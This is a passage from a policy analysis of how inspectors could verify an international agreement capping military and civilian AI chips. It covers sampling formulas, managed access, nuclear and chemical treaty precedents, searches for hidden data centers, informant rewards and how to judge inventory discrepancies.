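If 10,000 of the 50,000 chips were uncapped, each random pick would have a four-in-five chance of being capped. The chance that 14 picks were all capped would be 0.8 multiplied by itself 14 times, or about 4 percent. For other cases, inspectors can use an approximation that the IAEA published in a 1982 safeguards manual:

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

Here *n* is the number of chips to test and *N* is the number in the stock. *d* is the number of bad chips that inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the chance they accept of missing all of them. For a 95 percent chance of detection, β is 0.05.

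The formula comes from the chance that the sample misses every bad chip. If inspectors test *n* of *N* chips, the chance of missing a given bad chip is about 1 − n/N, so the chance of missing all *d* is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for *n* gives N × (1 − β^(1/d)). The term (d − 1)/2 is a correction, because each missed bad chip leaves fewer places outside the sample for the others.

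| Stock | Bad chips | Share of stock | Chips to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 defense chips | 10,000 uncapped | 20% | 14 |
| 50,000 defense chips | 500 uncapped | 1% | 298 |
| 50,000 defense chips | 16 uncapped | 0.03% | 8,537 |
| 2,000,000 civilian chips | 10,000 missing | 0.5% | 598 |

These numbers can be slightly higher than necessary. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr found that an exact method needs the same number of samples as the IAEA's formula or up to three fewer.

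The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends mostly on the share that are bad, and hardly at all on the size of the stock. Wendelberger, at Los Alamos, calculates that 99 items are enough to detect a 3 percent defect rate with 95 percent confidence, whether the stock has 15,000 items or 10 million. But a fixed percentage would be a poor target for an agreement about chips, because 3 percent of Country A's civilian stock is 60,000 chips, six times the quantity of concern. To detect a fixed number of bad chips, inspectors have to sample more as the stock grows. Baker calculates that in a hypothetical world with 2.5 billion AI chips, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation that used 10,000.

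Detecting as few as 16 uncapped chips, the draft agreement's monitoring threshold if each matches an H100, would require testing 17 percent of the pool, or 8,537 chips. At half an hour per chip, one bench would need 178 days of continuous testing. An army might accept 14 or even 298 interruptions in a visit, but not 8,537. A small sample gives weak assurance about small violations. With 500 uncapped chips in its pool, the army would pass a 14-chip test about 87 percent of the time.

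Faster chips also increase the number of chips inspectors must test, because the army would need fewer of them to reach the quantity of concern. The IAEA assumes that a cheat will falsify as few items as possible by falsifying each by the largest possible amount. If 2,500 faster chips were enough to reach the quantity of concern, inspectors would have to test 59 chips instead of 14. They should recalculate *d* whenever a faster chip goes on sale.

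The army can also choose where to put its uncapped chips. Suppose each of the five sites holds 10,000 chips and inspectors test 60 at each, 300 in all. If the army put 500 uncapped chips in one site, inspectors there would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If it put 100 in each site, the chance at any one site would drop to about 45 percent, but the chance of finding at least one across all five would still be 95 percent. The IAEA found the same pattern when it worked through three ways of spreading a diversion across seven kinds of uranium item. The combined chance holds only if inspectors visit all five sites at once or the army can't move chips between them.

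### What the formula assumes

The formula requires a random sample of individual chips, so the 14 chips should come from 14 different servers. If the army bought its uncapped chips in complete servers, testing all 16 chips in two servers gives only two independent samples. With a fifth of the servers uncapped, the team would then have a 64 percent chance of missing them all.

Sampling also assumes that the identity check works. Random misses are manageable. Even if the check overlooked half of all uncapped chips, 29 tests would be about as effective as 14 perfect ones. False mismatches cause more trouble because, under the IAEA's rule, a single defect counts as detection. At the 1.5 percent error rate that the trial of GPU fingerprints could not rule out, 298 legitimate chips would produce four or five false mismatches, and inspectors would have to retest each one by another method before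 drawing any conclusion. No sample size helps if the army learns to make any uncapped chip pass, because it would use the trick on all of them.

The third assumption, that nobody swaps chips during the visit, is the easiest to break. The army could run an uncapped chip under number 981 and keep the real chip 981 in a cupboard. When inspectors asked for 981, a technician would bring the real one, and it would pass every test. A full count might find the hidden chip. A better defense is for an inspector to watch the chip come out of its rack and stay with it until the test is over.

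A sample of 598 chips from the civilian stock would have about a one-in-four chance of including at least one of the 1,000 innocent losses assumed earlier. Inspectors could instead sample 1,200 chips and raise an alarm only if three or more were missing. That would limit false alarms to about 2 percent and still detect a diversion of 10,000 chips about 96 percent of the time.

### Managing access at a secret site

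Each way of protecting a defense site's secrets takes something away from the inspectors, though they can often recover part of it.

Shrouding means covering equipment with sheets or screens. At D3, it would hide the cabling, the cooling and any machines that have nothing to do with AI. It could also hide uncapped chips. Inspectors could ask the army to uncover a few cabinets chosen at random, and the same formula gives the number they would need to check. If a hall had 40 shrouded cabinets and eight contained uncapped chips, opening five would reveal at least one of the eight 69 percent of the time, and inspectors would need to open 12 to reach 95 percent.

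Site codes keep addresses out of the registry, but inspectors who visit a site still need to know where it is. If the army drove them to D3 in a van without windows, they couldn't tell whether D3 and D4 were different buildings. Chip fingerprints would stop the army from presenting the same chips at both, but it could still show inspectors a clean hall built for inspections while the real D3 operated elsewhere.

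The army will prefer to test chips in a neutral room, an empty space outside the classified hall where inspectors see only the chip and the bench. That would let it substitute capped chips from a cupboard for the ones in the racks. To guard against this, one inspector, without a camera or notebook, could follow each chip from the rack to the room. If the army refused, inspectors would learn that D3 could produce 60 capped chips with the right numbers, but very little about what was running in the hall.

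Escorts can lead inspectors through a hall along a fixed route to keep them from reading screens or wandering into an operations room. But the escorts also control the timing, so the site could move servers ahead of the group. Posting inspectors at the exits, as Baker proposes, would address this but requires a larger team. A full count also reveals the number of chips at the site.

Limits on visits protect the army's routine and stop a rival from using inspections to harass it. Suppose the army hid all its uncapped chips at one of five sites, and inspectors could make four visits a year, choosing a site at random each time. Even if their inspections never missed a chip, they would have a 59 percent chance of reaching the right site within a year. They would need 14 visits to reach 95 percent. With a small quota, it would be better to inspect all five sites on the same day once or twice a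 year, if the inspectorate had enough staff.

Cameras could cover some of the time between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* pairs chip counts with security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay in their data centers. At a defense site, a camera over the main door would also record who works there and when they come in during a crisis. The army might accept a camera at the loading bay, where it would record crates and few faces.

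### What the numbers and addresses reveal

Even a perfectly managed visit reveals facts that an army would rather keep secret. If the pool grew from 20,000 chips to 50,000 in a year, a rival would learn of a large, undisclosed new program. If 5,000 chips moved to a site beside a naval headquarters, the rival could guess which service had won the budget dispute.

Sampling also reveals information. If inspectors drew chips from the whole pool and saw each one's site code, 14 chips would give them only a crude idea of how the army had divided its computing, but 298 would let them estimate each site's share to within about 3 percentage points. Taking 60 chips from every site would avoid revealing these shares. However, if D3 secretly held 30,000 chips instead of 10,000, and 500 of them were uncapped, a sample of 60 would include at least one uncapped chip only about 64 percent of the time, so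 the army would have to declare a maximum number of chips for each site.

Baker thinks concerns about disclosing locations are manageable, since nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are. The missile sites disclosed under START I are a closer precedent, but they included silos built to survive an attack. Five ordinary buildings that hold most of an army's AI computing would be easier to destroy. The army could disperse the chips to protect them, but that would make inspections harder.

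The best way to reduce these conflicts is to keep AI computing apart from other sensitive military facilities. If the chips are inside an intelligence headquarters with 2,000 rooms, inspectors would have to check 1,900 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single secret server room, and no agency would allow that. If the chips are in a separate building with a dozen rooms, inspectors can see them all and the agency has little else there to hide. The army would have to pay for the building and for secure lines to it, and an enemy could identify the site more easily. Some systems, such as those on ships, can't move. But a state that insisted on mixing its chips with its most secret work would be causing its own access problem, and the agreement could require separate buildings for new sites.

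### One missile at a time under New START

New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year. Ten could take place at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight at places such as storage sites that held only undeployed ones. Inspectors named the site only after arriving in the country, and the host then had to freeze the movement of treaty-limited items there.

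At a missile base, officers told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the host showed them its front section so they could count the warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the number remained clear. If the host claimed that an object on the missile was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

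If a third of Russia's missiles had carried more warheads than declared, ten visits that each checked one random missile would have had a 98 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Small samples on repeated visits could work for chips in the same way, if the uncapped chips stayed in the pool all year. Warheads were easier to check in one respect, because inspectors could count them by eye even when they were covered. Inspectors can't tell whether a covered chip is capped by looking at it, so they have to take it out and run a program on it.

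Inspections also depend on both governments wanting them. The United States and Russia stopped visiting each other's sites in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Baker cites a State Department statement that the United States had found Russia in compliance every year, but those findings could not cover missiles that nobody had opened since the visits stopped. A chip agreement could make the exemption lapse after a fixed number of missed visits, and the army would then have to accept workload monitoring or shut the sites down. This rule would probably need an exception for genuine emergencies, with a short deadline.

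### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has more detailed rules for protecting secrets unrelated to a treaty. A member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The host can't simply refuse, but it can manage access by removing sensitive papers, shrouding equipment and logging off computers. It can also limit chemical analysis to testing for the presence of banned chemicals or their breakdown products. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

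Most of these measures would transfer easily to D3. The equivalent of restricted chemical analysis is a test bench that reports only whether a chip is within the cap. The convention also allows "random selective access", in which inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of buildings, or of their contents, to inspect. This is a form of sampling, and the host's secrets in the places inspectors do not choose stay hidden.

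If the host keeps inspectors out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing there is relevant. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look in from the doorway. A power meter could also help, because a running cluster needs a lot of electricity. A thousand H100s would draw about 1 megawatt, so a meter on the supply to a closed room could rule out a running cluster of that size. It couldn't rule out boxes of unused chips, so someone would have to look for those.

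The convention's timetable would be too slow for chips. The host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them inside the site's perimeter. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers holding 10,000 chips weigh roughly 160 tonnes, and a few trucks could remove them in a night. The convention requires the host to record vehicles leaving the site, but only from about 12 hours after the team arrives. For chips, that record should start when the inspectorate announces the visit. A declared site also has no good reason to need four days to admit inspectors, because its managers can agree on the shrouds, the route and the neutral room long before anyone arrives.

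No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so evidence of how these rules would work against a hostile host comes mostly from exercises. Members may have held back partly because a request amounts to a public accusation. Visits to D1 to D5 should therefore be routine, with their number fixed in advance, so that a visit to D3 isn't taken as an accusation.

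## Searching for undeclared chips and sites

Inspectors could visit all five declared defense sites on the same day, find every chip capped, and still miss an undeclared sixth site. Evidence of that site would have to come from satellites, suppliers, spies, insiders, or visits to places that Country A never listed.

The better a search is at finding hidden clusters, the more a rival learns when it finds nothing. Suppose the rival puts the chance that Country A's army has a hidden cluster at one in five (odds of 0.25). If the search would find such a cluster 80 percent of the time, finding nothing cuts the odds to 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, or a chance of about 5 percent. If it would find one only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 15 percent.

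The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China together could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, mostly through visible data centers and customer records, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In Country A, the remaining 1.5 percent would be 30,000 chips, three times the quantity of concern. *Additional research for Plan A* notes that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

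### What a running cluster gives away

In their July 2026 analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the enforcement measures in eight proposals into three tasks: keeping monitored chips under control, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored owners, and finding hidden chips. They examined how each task gets harder as facilities get smaller and concluded that finding hidden chips would fail first. An inspector can watch a known chip whether it is alone or among thousands, but a small hidden facility looks like many ordinary buildings.

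Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the best clue is the cooling equipment.

| Facility, in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very little else of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A few outdoor condensers beside a 12-meter container | Almost any building with air conditioning |

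A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to investigate.

Searchers can also look for backup generators and electrical substations, which Epoch AI uses to recognise AI data centers from above. Thermal images can show whether a site is running. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image with a resolution of 3.5 meters that it said revealed near-real-time activity at a bitcoin mine in Texas. But a bitcoin mine looks much like a building that contains AI chips, so searchers could confuse the two.

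A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out in a utility's electricity records, but smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that inspectors need the utility's cooperation and that a cheat could generate its own electricity. Internet traffic reveals even less, since the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

### The classifier behind the 10-megawatt figure

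Much of the evidence for the 10-megawatt line comes from a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It classifies buildings in satellite images as data centers or something else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Four misses are weak evidence about small sites, because a classifier that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. A perfect score on large sites also calls for caution, because a classifier that finds only 86 percent of them would still find all 20 in a sample of 20 about one time in twenty.

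Koopmanschap and Barten also make an engineering argument for a threshold near 10 megawatts, because large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. But an army could avoid towers by paying extra for rows of smaller chillers.

The larger problem is that researchers can test a classifier only on data centers they already know about, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would find a disguised one. False alarms are also a problem. If Country A had 500,000 buildings of a suitable size and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 500 false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat satellite images as a first filter and want other evidence to confirm any findings.

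### Hiding on purpose

The quantity of concern, 10,000 H100-equivalents, is about the smallest amount that searchers can mostly find when no one conceals it. With concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden facility of 100,000, which would have eight times the computing of the whole exempted defense pool, though they think hiding one would be difficult. So satellites alone can check for the quantity of concern only if the army doesn't try to hide it.

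Newer chips will make undeclared sites harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 10,000 would draw about 13. It also estimates that each year's chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as those of the year before. If that continued, the same computing would need about 8 megawatts with chips a year newer than the H100. With chips three years newer, it would need about 3 megawatts, which is the size of the largest data center Clymer's program missed.

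The army could also split 10,000 chips among ten buildings that each looked like a small hospital. Slow connections between them would hamper training, but each building could still run models by itself.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge that a state is more likely to hide a data center underground or in a disguised site on land than underwater. They studied whether a state could train a large model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and the heat would probably be invisible from above except in shallow, calm water. Maintenance is the main obstacle, because technicians in a large cluster constantly have to reseat and replace network parts by hand.

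One recommendation is to watch for cable-laying ships during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables, and commercial ships carry tracking transponders. This works well against a company, but a navy has its own shipyards and can sail without a transponder. A navy might also want the chips for running models, which is disrupted less than training when a few servers fail.

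### What survives on a military base

Searchers notice a hidden data center because something about it is unusual, and a military base makes many of those things normal.

| Signal | On a military base |
|---|---|
| Cooling equipment and heat | Still visible, but power plants, hospitals and simulators on the base produce similar signs |
| Construction | Still visible, with an easy cover story |
| Electricity records | Mostly lost if the base generates its own power |
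| Building permits and job advertisements | Mostly lost |
| Fences and guards | Useless, because every base has them |
| Low-altitude flights | Lost unless the agreement allows them |
| Purchases of chips and equipment | Still useful if the seller is abroad |

Power is less of a constraint for an army than for a company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state that builds them could probably power a covert site. A hidden cluster at the quantity of concern would need only a tenth of that output.

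Beijing Military City, a complex under construction in the southwest of the capital, illustrates how hard it can be to find an undeclared data center. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a post by the analyst Joe Webster, cites Financial Times reporting that the complex covers about 1,500 acres and shows signs of underground construction. Webster suggests that it could hide an AI data center but reports no public evidence that it does. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents would take up about 0.03 percent of the site. Even daily satellite images might not settle whether the complex contains one, because digging for a data center looks much like digging for a bunker.

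In an open society, a secret site can still leave ordinary records. The US National Security Agency built a 65-megawatt data center on a National Guard base in Utah in the early 2010s. The building's existence was public, and a newspaper later obtained the city's records of its water use after a state committee ordered their release. Country A might have no newspaper that would seek such records and no committee that could order their release.

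One advantage for searchers is that there are few bases. Country A might have 200, compared with 500,000 candidate buildings elsewhere, and rival intelligence services already photograph the bases. The agreement could require Country A to declare every building on military land that has more than 1 megawatt of cooling and say what it is for. Inspectors would compare the list with satellite images from the date of the baseline inventory and ask about any cooling equipment that appeared later.

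Countries could also agree to allow surveillance flights again. The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras, some of them infrared, over each other's entire territory, including military bases. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Baker and colleagues expect that a well-hidden data center with strong operational security would still be hard to find through inspections, supplier records and images.

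### Following the purchases

A hidden cluster needs other specialised parts besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest using the records of the companies that supply them. Network switches may be the most revealing of these parts. Teague and colleagues cite a design for 8,192 GPUs that uses 292 switches, so a cluster of 10,000 would need about 350. If the exemption limited the defense pool to slow links, the army would have no declared use for hundreds of fast switches.

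The army could still order the switches through a cloud company. Country A's 2,000,000 civilian chips would use about 71,000 switches on the same design, so an extra 350 would add half a percent. Tracking purchases is more useful when inspectors already suspect a particular buyer or address, and less useful if Country A makes the equipment itself.

### Tips from intelligence agencies

The IAEA has faced the same difficulty for decades. Baker counts four states where the agency investigated undeclared nuclear facilities, and tips from intelligence agencies played the main role in three. The IAEA has no spies, so it relies on its own limited information and what governments volunteer.

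Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material but did not detect a large secret nuclear program, part of which was at the same complex. After the war, a defector and American intelligence helped inspectors find the equipment that Iraq had used to enrich uranium.

In 1992, the agency's laboratory analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. But it was American satellite images that pointed to two hidden waste sites where inspectors might find out how much it had separated. A chip inspectorate would probably be in a similar position. It could calculate that 40,000 chips were missing from Country A's balance without knowing which building to visit.

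The best-known exception is Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which an exiled opposition group exposed in August 2002. Many analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave the group the information.

Later Iranian cases mostly fit the older pattern. Western agencies had been watching an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow for some time before Iran declared it in September 2009. In 2018 Israel publicly named a warehouse in Tehran, and the following year inspectors found uranium particles there, although Iran had already emptied it. The agency's own sampling was decisive once it knew where to go. Chips leave no such particles, so chip inspectors who reached a site after it had been emptied would learn less.

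Baker finds no known major failure under the IAEA's stronger inspection agreements, but few states are known to have attempted serious violations under them. Intelligence agencies also helped, so it is hard to tell how well the agreements worked on their own.

An inspectorate without its own intelligence would need a legal right to receive tips, and it would need staff who can check them. Some tips are based on false evidence. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Governments also hold back information to protect their sources, or pass it on too late. In April 2008 the United States briefed the agency about a suspected reactor in Syria, seven months after Israel had bombed it.

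In an agreement between the United States and China, each country's own agencies would do most of the searching. A smaller party would have to trust one of the two countries, or buy commercial satellite images and rely on insiders.

### What the 2026 whistleblower bill would pay

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) would reward people who report violations of American export controls, including chip smuggling. The Senate passed it in May 2026, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It was pending in the House on June 11, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026).

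An informant whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, a range Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) repeated after the vote. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping drives to Huawei. A fine of that size would bring an informant $30 million to $90 million.

The text introduced in April 2025 sets out the protections:

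- People could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, though the Commerce Department could ask for their identity before paying.
- The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would normally finish an investigation within another 180.
- An employer could not punish someone for reporting. A worker who won a retaliation case would get the job back, double the lost pay and legal costs.
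- Foreigners would qualify unless they were on a sanctions list.

Lawfare supports the idea with the case of the TSMC dies in Huawei's chips, which someone who knew about the orders could have reported long before an outside firm took a finished chip apart.

### People bound by military secrecy

The bill is much better suited to a company's sales clerk than to an army engineer. It excludes federal employees acting within their duties, and it generally bars awards for information obtained by committing a crime. There are exceptions, such as when the informant reasonably believed the report was needed to stop serious financial harm. These exceptions restore the award but do not protect the informant from prosecution for revealing classified information.

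American law lets intelligence employees take classified complaints to inspectors general and to the congressional intelligence committees. In Country A, though, the government would be the violator, and an employee would have to report it to a foreign inspectorate. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, described its weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

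An agreement could reduce the legal risk by requiring each party to make one narrow kind of report lawful. A soldier could tell the inspectorate the address, type and number of any undeclared or uncapped chips, but not what the chips were doing. The state has already promised to declare the address, type and number, so it has little ground for calling them secret.

Informants would also have to be paid differently, since a government that hides chips will not pay the inspectorate a fine that they could share. A fixed reward from the agreement's own budget would be simpler. At 2025 prices, 10,000 chips would cost $310 million, and one percent of that is $3.1 million, which is probably enough to start a new life abroad. The agreement should promise residence in another country too, because the informant may need it more than the money.

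In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is confident that insiders would expose a secret training network. The network in its example needs tens of thousands of separate sites, each visited by technicians, and MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that nobody would talk. A single hidden cluster on a base might involve 300 people. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 95 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it would be 26 percent.

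The lower figure seems more realistic for soldiers whose families live in an authoritarian state, where a law protecting informants would mean little. People who can leave, such as foreign maintenance engineers, contractors' staff and retired officers, are more likely to inform. Such a scheme would be worth having because it is cheap, but the army would be right to worry that a rival's spies might use it to recruit. The inspectorate should therefore accept only the three permitted facts and destroy anything else it receives.

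### Visiting a place that nobody declared

A tip needs a follow-up visit, which a state can refuse. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of the two North Korean waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

A delayed inspection can still produce evidence if someone is watching the exits. In June 1991, Iraq kept inspectors out of a military site near Fallujah while trucks carried enrichment equipment away. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed the trucks.

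The army could truck chips away overnight, but it would have to leave behind the hall that housed them, so a challenge inspection should look for a hall with 10 megawatts of electrical supply, heavy cooling pipes and hundreds of rack positions. An empty hall of that kind on a military base would need a convincing explanation. An empty storeroom would not look unusual, so inspectors would have a chance of finding boxed chips only if they arrived before the army moved the chips.

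The chance of finding hidden chips also depends on how many sites inspectors can visit. Suppose satellites and purchase records leave 40 suspicious buildings, and one contains the chips. Seven challenge inspections a year would give inspectors about an 18 percent chance of choosing the right one. If a tip cut the list to ten, the chance would be 70 percent.

Governments are unlikely to set the number of inspections by calculation. In early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The two governments did not agree on inspections, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

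In a chip agreement, a minimum number of challenge inspections might be as useful as a maximum. If each side had to carry out at least two a year, requests would become routine, and inspectors would get practice entering military buildings before a real suspicion arose.

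## Deciding what a discrepancy means

Counts, samples and searches will all turn up discrepancies with Country A's declaration, and most will be mistakes. Before anyone can respond to a discrepancy, someone has to decide whether it is a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis once inspectors have detected a violation and leave open what should follow.

### Errors in honest inventories

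Audits of the American military suggest how many mistakes to expect from an armed force that isn't trying to fool inspectors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined F-35 fighter spare parts that the Defense Department owns and contractors manage. Its *F-35 Program* (2023) counted about a million lost parts worth $85 million and found that the department had reviewed the circumstances of only 2 percent of the losses. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the program office had settled responsibility for 60,000 parts, which would be closer to 6 percent. On either figure, more than 90 percent of the losses had no official explanation.

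Much of the trouble came from a dispute over whether the F-35 parts counted as government-furnished property, which Defense Department offices and contractors had argued about since 2015. Meanwhile, the program office did not enter the parts in an official property system, and GAO found that the main contractors kept the records. The office then spent about $12 million on an inventory and still could not give the parts' cost, number or locations, according to AviationPros' *Pentagon Cannot Account for Thousands of F-35 Parts, GAO Says*. Contractors' chips at a defense site could cause the same dispute, so the agreement should make one office responsible for every chip at the site.

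An army should keep better track of AI chips than of the lost F-35 parts, which were worth only about $85 each. But expensive items with serial numbers also go uncounted. In January 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that serial-number inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion of sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine. An overdue inventory doesn't mean that weapons were lost, and the inspector general did not examine whether anyone had diverted them.

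If 1 percent of the entries for Country A's defense pool were wrong, inspectors would have 500 discrepancies to explain. They might reasonably be more suspicious of an army whose records contained no errors, because someone may have cleaned up the list before they saw it.

### What each anomaly could mean

| Anomaly | Innocent explanations | Guilty explanations | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
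| Missing chip | Wrong site code, unrecorded repair, theft, scrapping without a witness | Someone moved it to a hidden site | Search other sites and repair boxes for its number, examine the scrap, and compare loss rates across owners |
| Extra chip | Late paperwork, a supplier's shipping error | The army has a secret source of chips | Ask the maker when and to whom it sold the chip, then check more chips from the racks |
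| Wrong type | Mislabeled delivery, faulty test bench | An uncapped chip is running under a capped chip's number | Repeat the test on another bench and compare the chip's fingerprint with the one taken at registration |
| Broken custody record | Missing signature, seal damaged on the road | Someone opened the crate and swapped the chips | Fingerprint every chip in the crate |
| Unexplained production | Better yield than expected, test wafers counted as products | The fab is hiding dies | Count the rejected dies and compare output with purchases of memory and packaging |

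Each test should use some evidence that Country A's army did not produce. If a ministry explains a missing signature with its own letter, inspectors learn very little.

The number of chips involved is a poor guide to how serious a discrepancy is. Site D3 could be missing 300 capped chips (75 H100-equivalents) because armies acting in good faith sometimes lose equipment. A single H100 running under chip 981's number would be much more alarming, because hardly any honest mistake would explain that.

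### From a question to a finding

Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence, from least to most burdensome: ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious area, use more intrusive checks, demand a pause in computing, and impose partial penalties.

Suppose inspectors can't find those 300 capped chips at D3. They ask the army to explain within 14 days. The army finds 210 of them at D4, where a clerk hadn't recorded their arrival, and the registry adds a correction. Another 60 are in sealed boxes awaiting destruction. For the last 30, inspectors recount D3 and take larger samples at the other four sites. Baker and colleagues point out that the cost of such an investigation gives the inspected side a reason to keep better records. If the 30 never turn up, the inspectorate can record them as unresolved and stop looking, since they amount to less than eight H100-equivalents.

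Now suppose the recount finds the H100 under chip 981's number, a second laboratory confirms its type, and its fingerprint doesn't match the registration. Inspectors should then ask for access beyond the normal limits, such as interviews with technicians and a look inside every shrouded cabinet. They could also demand that D3 shut down while they work. A shutdown would stop a violation at D3 but not at a hidden site. The army might also need D3's computers in a crisis, so the agreement should limit how long a shutdown can last. If the army refuses to cooperate, Baker and colleagues suggest presuming a violation, as nuclear inspectors may do.

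The last step is a formal finding of non-compliance, which is a political decision. At the IAEA, a board of 35 governments makes that decision after inspectors report to it. The board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, three years after the plant at Natanz was publicly revealed. If a chip agreement required approval from a council in which the United States and China each held a veto, either could block a finding against itself. The inspectorate could instead send both governments its evidence by a fixed deadline, after which either could apply penalties listed in the agreement.

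Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, wants an agreed procedure that always ends by attributing an anomaly to either technical error or malice. That is a good aim, but sometimes there won't be enough evidence to decide. Baker and colleagues' partial penalties suit those cases, because they also discourage a state from splitting one large violation into small, ambiguous ones. For example, inspectors could treat every uncapped civilian chip still missing at the deadline as if the army had it, and subtract its computing power from the ceiling on the defense pool. Losing 300 H100s would then mean 1,200 fewer capped chips for the army, whoever had lost them. The ministry would have a strong reason to search for the missing chips, though an honest army would sometimes lose computing power because of a company's carelessness.

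### False alarms and missed violations

Suppose inspectors log 1,000 anomalies over several years, and cheating caused ten of them. Their test flags 90 percent of violations and 10 percent of innocent cases. They drop every case it doesn't flag and apply a second, independent test with the same error rates to the rest.

| | Innocent cases still under suspicion | Violations still under suspicion | Chance that a suspicious case is a violation |
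|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| After one test | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| After two tests | 10 | 8 | 45% |
| After three tests | 1 | 7 | 88% |

A government that made an accusation after one test would be wrong 11 times out of 12. After three tests it would usually be right, but it would have missed about three of the ten violations. Changing the threshold can't remove this trade-off, because a stricter threshold clears more cheats and a looser one accuses more honest owners. To reduce both errors, inspectors need better tests or more of them.

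More disruptive responses should therefore require stronger evidence. A request for documents is easy enough to send in all 1,000 cases, but a shutdown would be too disruptive to order each time. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if one side treated every technical fault as cheating, and cites the overconfident American assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. He also wants the equipment tested before deployment to learn what its typical false alarms look like.

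### Combining checks

Suppose Country A hides 10,000 uncapped chips. Purchase records have a 30 percent chance of exposing them, informants 40 percent, and satellite images 50 percent. If the three checks are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failing:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

The chance that at least one succeeds is 79 percent. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is fairly optimistic because of mechanisms like these. It concedes that no single tool would defeat a determined state but argues that several together could expose such a state, partly because finding one site can lead investigators to the rest.

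But one deception can defeat more than one check. If the army puts the chips in an existing bunker and staffs it only with trusted soldiers, satellite images show no construction and nobody informs on the site. That leaves only the purchase records, and the chance of detection falls to 30 percent. If a rival thinks there is an even chance that the army has found such a bunker, it should put the overall chance of detection at about 55 percent, halfway between 79 and 30.

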